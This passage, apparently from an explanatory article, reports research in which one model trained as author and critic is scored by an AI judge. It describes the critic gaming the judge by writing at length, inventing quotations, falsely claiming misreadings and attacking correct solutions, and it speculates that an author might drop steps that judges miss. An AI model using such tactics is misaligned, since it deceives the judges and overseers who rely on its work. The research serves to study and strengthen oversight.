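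Adding a critic helped considerably. Kenton's team trained the same model to play both author and critic, and the critic earned the share of the votes that the author lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the author's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak afterward, which matters more to a supervisor without an answer key.

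The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by switching off its extended reasoning, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. Letting the author reply made the weakened judge more accurate. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had little effect because the reward favoured attacking them. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

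A program that checks quotations and recalculates limits would stop the crudest of these bluffs. But nobody seems to have trained an author model against a checker for physical limits, so we don't know what else the model would learn to do. An obvious possibility is that it would leave out the cooling temperature, since AI judges often pass work with a missing step.
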